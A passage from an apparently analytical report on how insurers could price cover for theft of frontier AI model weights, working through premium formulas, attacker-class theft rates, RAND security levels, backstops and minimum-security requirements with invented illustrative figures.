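Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is an example of a mutual insurer. Its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and once helped bring about the removal of a utility's chief executive. After large losses, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, a power it has never used (InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*). If ten developers each paid $15.4 million a year, the same rule would raise up to $1.54 billion, enough to cover one $1 billion theft but not two.

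A developers' mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does, to gain expertise that ordinary insurers lack. But AI companies competing for the same customers have more to hide from each other than electric utilities in different regions do, and a developer might not want a competitor's engineer to inspect the system that protects its weights. The mutual could hire independent inspectors instead, but it would lose some of that expertise. Its members would also share suppliers, so a single flaw could lead to thefts from several members just when the mutual needed them to contribute more money.

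Schwarcz and Wolff, two scholars who have studied cyber insurance, argue that insurers will struggle to price differences between individual AI companies. Trout largely accepts this, but replies that even a crude price based on a company's size and activities would discourage excessive risk, and that insurers can refuse cover to companies without specific safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of compulsory insurance, but it does little to support a security discount, because a price based on size gives a developer no reward for protecting its weights better.

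Governments might also leave safety to insurers and never develop their own expertise. Trout considers this a real danger but notes that insurers have sometimes tested measures that governments later made compulsory. He and his colleagues also concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, which is how a stolen model would probably hurt people.

A government backstop would pay for losses above the private layers. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophic AI losses, based on Price-Anderson, and introduce it in stages. The Paris Convention, an international nuclear agreement, offers another template. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states jointly. The paper predicts disputes over which AI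 incidents would qualify. The theft of a model that nobody has yet used for harm would be an obvious case for dispute, because these proposals mainly aim to compensate victims, not to repay a developer for lost profits.

A backstop could lead developers and insurers to take more risk, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. The government could charge for it according to each developer's security, which would correct the main fault of the terrorism programme. But to set those charges, it would need the same estimates that private insurers lack. Its advantages over a private insurer are that its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal weights, and that it can borrow enough to survive a huge loss in the first year.

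### Whether ordinary insurance will adapt

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unfounded. They point out that many existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

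The cyber market's record partly supports them. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout concludes from cases like this that insurers usually price a catastrophe competently once they recognise that it could happen. But cyber insurers also protected themselves with exclusions and low limits, so their profits don't prove they could have covered the whole risk.

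Abraham and Sharkey also recommend dividing AI liability into separate categories, so that a problem in one doesn't delay the others. The same approach could work for weight theft. Insurers could sell frontier developers more cover for investigation and repairs while still working out how to price liability and lost profits.

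## Turning a security level into a premium adjustment

To turn a security level into a price, an insurer has to estimate how often each kind of attacker tries to steal the weights, and decide which thefts the policy covers.

### A formula written for AI agents

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed a pricing formula for insuring AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little human supervision:

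premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Probability here is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is how much the customer uses its agents. The next three terms adjust the expected loss for the agent's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and accumulation risk. The final division works like the earlier loading formula.

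The probability would come from the tests that Trout and colleagues recommend while loss records are too sparse or too old. An evaluator gives the agent tasks like those it will do in use and counts its failures. As an invented example, suppose a customer-service agent wrongly grants a refund in 2 of 10,000 test conversations, each mistake costs $50, and the company has a million conversations a year. The expected loss is 0.0002 × $50 × 1,000,000, or $10,000 a year. Hired attackers would also try to make the agent misbehave, to find out how bad the worst failures could be.

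Test results also apply only to the system tested, and two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates depending on their safeguards. Trout and colleagues want insurers to give substantial discounts for good safeguards, and point out that engineering reports can make nuclear insurers' premiums differ by up to about 40%.

An underwriter using this formula could easily count the same safeguard twice. A well-protected agent fails fewer tests, which lowers the probability, and it could then also get a lower system factor for the same protection. Trout and colleagues intend the system factor partly for features whose effect is hard to measure, so the underwriter should leave out of it any safeguard already reflected in the test results.

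The main problem in pricing weight theft is estimating its probability. An evaluator can count the mistakes AI agents make in ordinary use, but a theft happens only if someone attempts it, and tests can't show how often thieves will try.

Exposure also has to be measured differently for weight theft than for agent errors. An agent that handles twice as many conversations will make about twice as many mistakes, but a developer with twice as many customers isn't twice as likely to lose its weights. Better measures would be the number of copies of the weights, the number of people who can reach them, and how much a thief would want the model. Severity is also harder to test. Testers might establish that an agent can never transfer more than $1,000, which caps the loss, but they can't determine what a thief would do with a stolen model by testing the developer's systems.

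### Adding up the attackers

An insurer can deal with the missing attempts by estimating them separately for each class of attacker:

yearly theft rate = sum over all classes of (serious attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds at the developer's security level)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure to estimate how much AI helps computer criminals. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. It sorts attackers by RAND's operational capacities and models nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state.

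The table applies the formula to a developer at two security levels, using invented figures. "Capable groups" are attackers such as crime syndicates and corporate spies. An underwriter could add a separate row for insiders.

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Success, weaker level | Success, stronger level | Theft rate, weaker level | Theft rate, stronger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.2 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.02% |
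| Capable groups | 0.03 | 30% | 5% | 0.90% | 0.15% |
| Leading states | 0.01 | 80% | 60% | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| Total | 0.24 | | | 2.10% | 0.77% |

The rating factor for the stronger level, compared with the weaker one, is 0.77 ÷ 2.10, or 0.37. If the insurer pays $500 million for an average theft and the loading is 35%, the premiums are:

weaker level: $500 million × 0.021 ÷ 0.65 = $16.2 million

stronger level: $500 million × 0.0077 ÷ 0.65 = $5.9 million

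A schedule that starts from the average developer would need different factors. If developers were split evenly between the two levels, the average theft rate would be about 1.44%, and the factors would be 1.46 for the weaker developer and 0.54 for the stronger one. The stronger developer would still pay 37% of what the weaker one paid.

The insurer also has to define a serious attempt. If it counted every fraudulent email, there would be thousands of attempts a year, each with a tiny chance of success. The insurer can use a broad or a narrow definition, as long as it uses the same one to estimate the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. An expert who includes fraudulent emails when estimating the number of attempts, but considers only spies when estimating the success rate, will produce a theft rate that is far too high.

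### One rating, several discounts

The next table keeps the developer's defences exactly as they were and changes either the policy or the number of attempts by states.

| Policy and attackers | Premium, weaker level | Premium, stronger level | Factor | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $16.2 million | $5.9 million | 0.37 | $10.2 million |
| Policy excludes theft by states | $10.0 million | $1.3 million | 0.13 | $8.7 million |
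| Same exclusion, but the insurer can prove a state did it only half the time | $13.1 million | $3.6 million | 0.28 | $9.5 million |
| States make 0.05 attempts a year, and the policy covers them | $40.8 million | $24.4 million | 0.60 | $16.4 million |

The same improvement in security can therefore justify a discount of 87%, 63% or 40%. The factor is an average of how much the improvement reduces each class's chance of success, weighted by the class's share of thefts at the weaker level. Criminals account for 19% of those thefts, capable groups for 43% and states for 38%:

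0.19 × (0.1 ÷ 2) + 0.43 × (5 ÷ 30) + 0.38 × (60 ÷ 80) = 0.37

The factor would be 0.05 if only criminals attacked and 0.75 if only states did. An insurer that knows the developer's exact security level but not who is attacking could justify any factor in between.

The total number of attempts doesn't affect the factor. If every class of attacker tried twice as often, both premiums would double and the discount would stay at 63%. An insurer could therefore badly misjudge how often thieves try and still get the ratio between careful and careless developers' premiums right, as long as it had the right mix of attackers.

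The insurer would also need to know how the cost of a theft depends on who commits it. If a state steals the weights and uses its copy in secret, the insurer may pay for little more than an investigation. If a theft by a state cost the insurer $100 million and any other theft cost $500 million, the factor would fall from 0.37 to 0.20.

The largest percentage discount in the table produces the smallest saving in dollars. Excluding state theft removes the part of the risk that better security reduces least, so the percentage discount is larger but applies to a smaller premium.

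These results also show a problem with using premiums as a public measure of safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that insurers could turn confidential assessments of AI companies into public prices and exclusions, and calls an insurance price "a single, continuously updating number". In the illustration, the weaker developer's premium drops from $16.2 million to $10.0 million when the insurer excludes state theft, so someone who saw only the price might conclude that the developer had become safer.

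### Where the numbers would come from

An insurer can't take the success rates from RAND's scores, because they describe single steps against a target with basic defences and are too coarse. The lowest score covers everything up to 20%, so it includes both the 2% and the 0.1% in the criminals' row, even though the first is twenty times the second.

Murray and colleagues show what asking experts directly would involve. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, each expert had to make about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

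The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no such limit. This disagreement makes weight theft harder to price, because the number of attempts is the input that tests can't provide. Data on attempts are also scarce, because attackers rarely publish their failures. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also relies on experts because there is little data on losses linked to AI.

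An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played the part of five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. If the humans were closer to the truth, an insurer that used such a model to estimate the number of attempts would charge too little. Newer models may do better, but nobody has a record of real attempts to check them against.

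When experts disagree about how often attempts occur, the insurer should average the theft rates before calculating the factor. Suppose it thinks 0.01 and 0.05 attempts a year by states are equally likely. The average is 0.03, which gives theft rates of 3.7% and 1.97% and a factor of 0.53. Averaging the two factors from the table, 0.37 and 0.60, would give 0.48, which would make the discount too large.

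### Thresholds and multipliers

Many cyber insurance schedules multiply together several factors that each adjust the premium slightly, whereas a developer reaches a RAND level only by meeting all of its requirements. Suppose a level had 20 requirements and an insurer applied a factor of 0.95 for each one met. A developer that met all 20 would pay 0.36 times the base premium, and one that met 19 would pay 0.38 times. But if the missing requirement is control over copies of the weights, a thief may be able to ignore the other 19, and the correct factor could be close to 1.

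Whether multiplication is right depends on how the defences fit together. If a thief has to get through three layers that fail independently, with a 50% chance at each, the chance of getting through all three is 12.5%. Halving the chance at any one layer halves the overall chance.

The effects of defences against different routes don't multiply like this. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of hacking in and a 20% chance of bribing an employee, and the developer cuts the chance of hacking to 2%. Murray and colleagues distinguish attackers who can try several methods from those who have to choose one.

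| Thief's approach | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Tries both routes | 36% | 21.6% |
| Picks the better route | 20% | 20% |

Defences against hacking have become ten times as good, but the risk has fallen by 40% at most. A schedule that multiplied the premium by 0.1 for this improvement would reduce it far too much.

A strict threshold causes the opposite problem. RAND's SL1 and every higher level require unattended screens to lock. A developer with excellent protection for its weights could fail SL3 because some office laptops stay unlocked, and in the illustration it might then pay $16.2 million instead of $5.9 million. RAND describes its attacker classes as points on a continuum, so the risk doesn't jump wherever the level changes.

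An insurer could combine the two methods by making a few requirements essential and adjusting the premium slightly for the rest. Choosing the essential ones would be difficult, because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. Their opinions therefore support pricing a whole level better than they support pricing each measure separately.

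### Better security, more valuable models

The illustration assumes that attackers target developers at both security levels equally often, but the developers with the strongest security may also have the models that thieves most want. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which Anthropic expected more capable models to need stronger protection, including against theft by states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a foreign adversary with stolen weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage, which gives states a strong reason to target the best models.

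The discount would disappear if all three classes tried only 2.7 times as often at the stronger developer, because its theft rate would then equal the weaker one's. The same would happen if only states increased their attempts, from 0.01 a year to 0.032. A more valuable model could also make each theft more expensive.

An insurer that compared developers' records without allowing for the value of their models might even find more thefts at the better-protected developers. It should therefore price model value separately from security, through the exposure and severity terms. A developer that upgrades its security and trains a much better model in the same year could deserve both a lower security factor and a higher premium.

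### Ratings that age

As attackers improve, a rating can go out of date before the policy ends. Suppose the theft rate at the stronger level rises steadily after the audit and, a year later, reaches the rate the weaker level had at the time of the audit. The average rate over the year would be about 1.44%, and the correct factor would be 0.68, not 0.37.

If the developer instead had an audit every quarter and fully restored its protection each time, the average rate would be 0.94% and the factor 0.45. The premium would fall from $11.0 million to $7.2 million, so the developer would save money if the three extra audits and the repairs cost less than $3.8 million. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar schedule for AI agents, with technical tests about every quarter, a full audit every year, and frequent revisions to the standard.

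In the scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage. None of these was consistently the most important. An insurer that retests only the defences would miss much of the change in risk.

Attacks can also come in bursts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models a company whose security decays unless it keeps spending. Each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. With the values used in one simulation, each attack directly sets off 0.6 more on average. Those set off others in turn, so in the long run there are 2.5 times as many attacks as there would be without this effect.

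The figures are for organisations that face a huge number of attacks, so they don't apply to weight theft. But the risk of weight theft could rise in a similar way if a serious flaw in widely used software became public, or if one theft showed other thieves how to do it. An annual premium would not reflect the higher risk until renewal. An insurer could reserve the right to reinspect after such an event, but the developer would then be less certain of keeping its cover when it most needed it.

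### Shared suppliers

A developer's own security may do little against a flaw in a product that all its competitors use. In the formula from Trout and colleagues, the accumulation factor multiplies everything else, including the adjustment for security, so an insurer that followed it literally would give a discount on that shared risk too.

If the accumulation factor is 1.5, the weaker developer's premium rises from $16.2 million to $24.2 million, including $8.1 million for accumulation. The stronger developer pays $8.9 million, including only $3.0 million for accumulation, although the same flaw could expose both developers. If the insurer charged each of them $8.1 million for the shared risk, the stronger developer would pay $14.0 million and its factor would be 0.58.

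The right figure is probably between 0.37 and 0.58, because the higher levels also cover suppliers. Under RAND's SL3, a developer's supply chain should be as secure as the developer itself, and SL5 allows only software and hardware that the developer makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. A developer that replaced a shared supplier with a separate one would deserve a lower accumulation charge, even if the new product were no more secure.

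### Would the saving pay for the security?

In the original illustration, moving to the stronger level saves the developer $10.2 million a year in premiums. RAND doesn't give a price for each level, but says the cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next.

The economists Gordon and Loeb devised a well-known way to decide how much extra security is worth buying, which Callegaro and colleagues summarise. Let p be the probability of an attack, v the chance that it succeeds now, S(z) the chance after spending a further z on security, and ℓ the loss. Then:

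net benefit = (v − S(z)) × p × ℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb showed that, under two common assumptions about how security spending reduces the chance of a successful attack, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. (The rating factor is also 0.37 by coincidence.) The weaker developer's expected insured loss is $10.5 million a year, so it should spend at most an extra $3.9 million a year on security.

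That limit depends on each extra dollar of security spending reducing the expected loss by less than the one before. Security levels may not work that way, since a half-finished isolated network might provide hardly any protection. In the illustration, the whole upgrade reduces the expected loss by $6.65 million a year. If it cost $5 million a year and had no effect until it was complete, the developer should buy it even though the cost is above the 37% limit.

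The insured loss is also only part of the damage. If a theft cost the developer and the public $10 billion in total, the weaker developer's expected loss would be $210 million a year, and the limit would be $77 million, far more than the $10.2 million discount.

A large developer might barely notice the $10.2 million discount. Anthropic takes in that much in less than an hour and a half at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Slower research could easily cost more than the discount saves at SL4, where RAND expects considerable sacrifices in productivity. The saving might matter more to a smaller company.

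Even a $10.2 million discount is probably too large. It exceeds the $6.65 million reduction in expected loss because the loading shrinks along with the premium. But inspecting a well-protected developer costs at least as much as inspecting a careless one, and the insurer still needs enough capital to pay for a theft. If the loading stayed at about $5.7 million, the stronger developer would pay $9.5 million and its factor would be 0.59.

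### Rewarding a clean record

Car insurers often use a bonus-malus system, lowering the premium after a year without claims and raising it after an accident. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (Xiang, Neufeld and colleagues, 2021) tests this system for cyber insurance in a mathematical model. The insured company decides each year whether to pay for protection and whether to make a claim. In a numerical example, a well-designed contract overcame moral hazard and benefited the insurer. The paper also cites earlier studies which found that premiums encourage a company to invest in security only if they vary with how much it invests.

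Claims for weight theft are too rare for this to work. In the illustration, the stronger developer has a 93% chance of going ten years without a theft, and the weaker one has an 81% chance. Both would probably collect the full bonus, whatever they spent on security.

Bonus-malus also encourages policyholders to pay for small losses themselves to protect their discount. A developer might not report a minor intrusion for the same reason, and the insurer would lose one of its few sources of information. A bonus for passing inspections, with no penalty for reporting intrusions, would avoid this.

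### A discount or a minimum level?

Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer below a certain level, as many cyber insurers do with companies that lack multifactor login.

Setting a minimum security level requires less knowledge than setting a discount. The insurer has to believe that developers below the minimum are much riskier, but it doesn't have to know whether the right premium factor is 0.13 or 0.60. Evidence from ordinary cyber claims also supports minimums better than discounts, because scores identified the worst companies but barely separated good ones from excellent ones.

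A minimum security level also reduces adverse selection. If an insurer covered one developer at each level and charged both the same premium, about $11.0 million, the stronger one would pay nearly twice its fair price and might leave. The insurer would then have to charge the weaker one $16.2 million. If the insurer accepted only developers at the stronger level, it could charge $5.9 million without this problem.

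SL3 seems the most realistic minimum for cover today. It is meant to protect against crime syndicates and insiders, and penetration tests can provide reasonably good evidence that a company meets it. Requiring SL4 now might leave the insurer with no customers. Even with SL3 as the minimum, some companies would have to improve their security before they could buy cover. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

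If the insurer could refuse to pay whenever a requirement had lapsed, the developer might pay millions for a policy that a single late software update could void. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time in between to fix problems. A developer that failed to fix them would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. This process would also make the jump in price at a threshold less abrupt.

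Competition could lead insurers to lower the minimum, as it once discouraged cyber insurers from setting strict requirements. Trout and colleagues think shared standards and audits can help prevent this by giving underwriters a common baseline even when prices are falling. Competition also discourages insurers from paying for expensive inspections. Trout points out that if one insurer helps a developer improve its security, a competitor can offer that developer a lower price without paying for the work.

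A minimum security level gives developers no reason to exceed it, but discounts for better security can. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30% safer still. Insurers will never have nearly as many weight thefts to learn from as car journeys, but they could monitor a developer's defences in a similar way, for example by continuously checking how many copies of the weights exist.

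For now, an insurer could more easily justify requiring SL3 and offering a modest discount for higher levels than setting a precise price for every level. The discount for SL4 should apply mainly to policies that cover theft by states.
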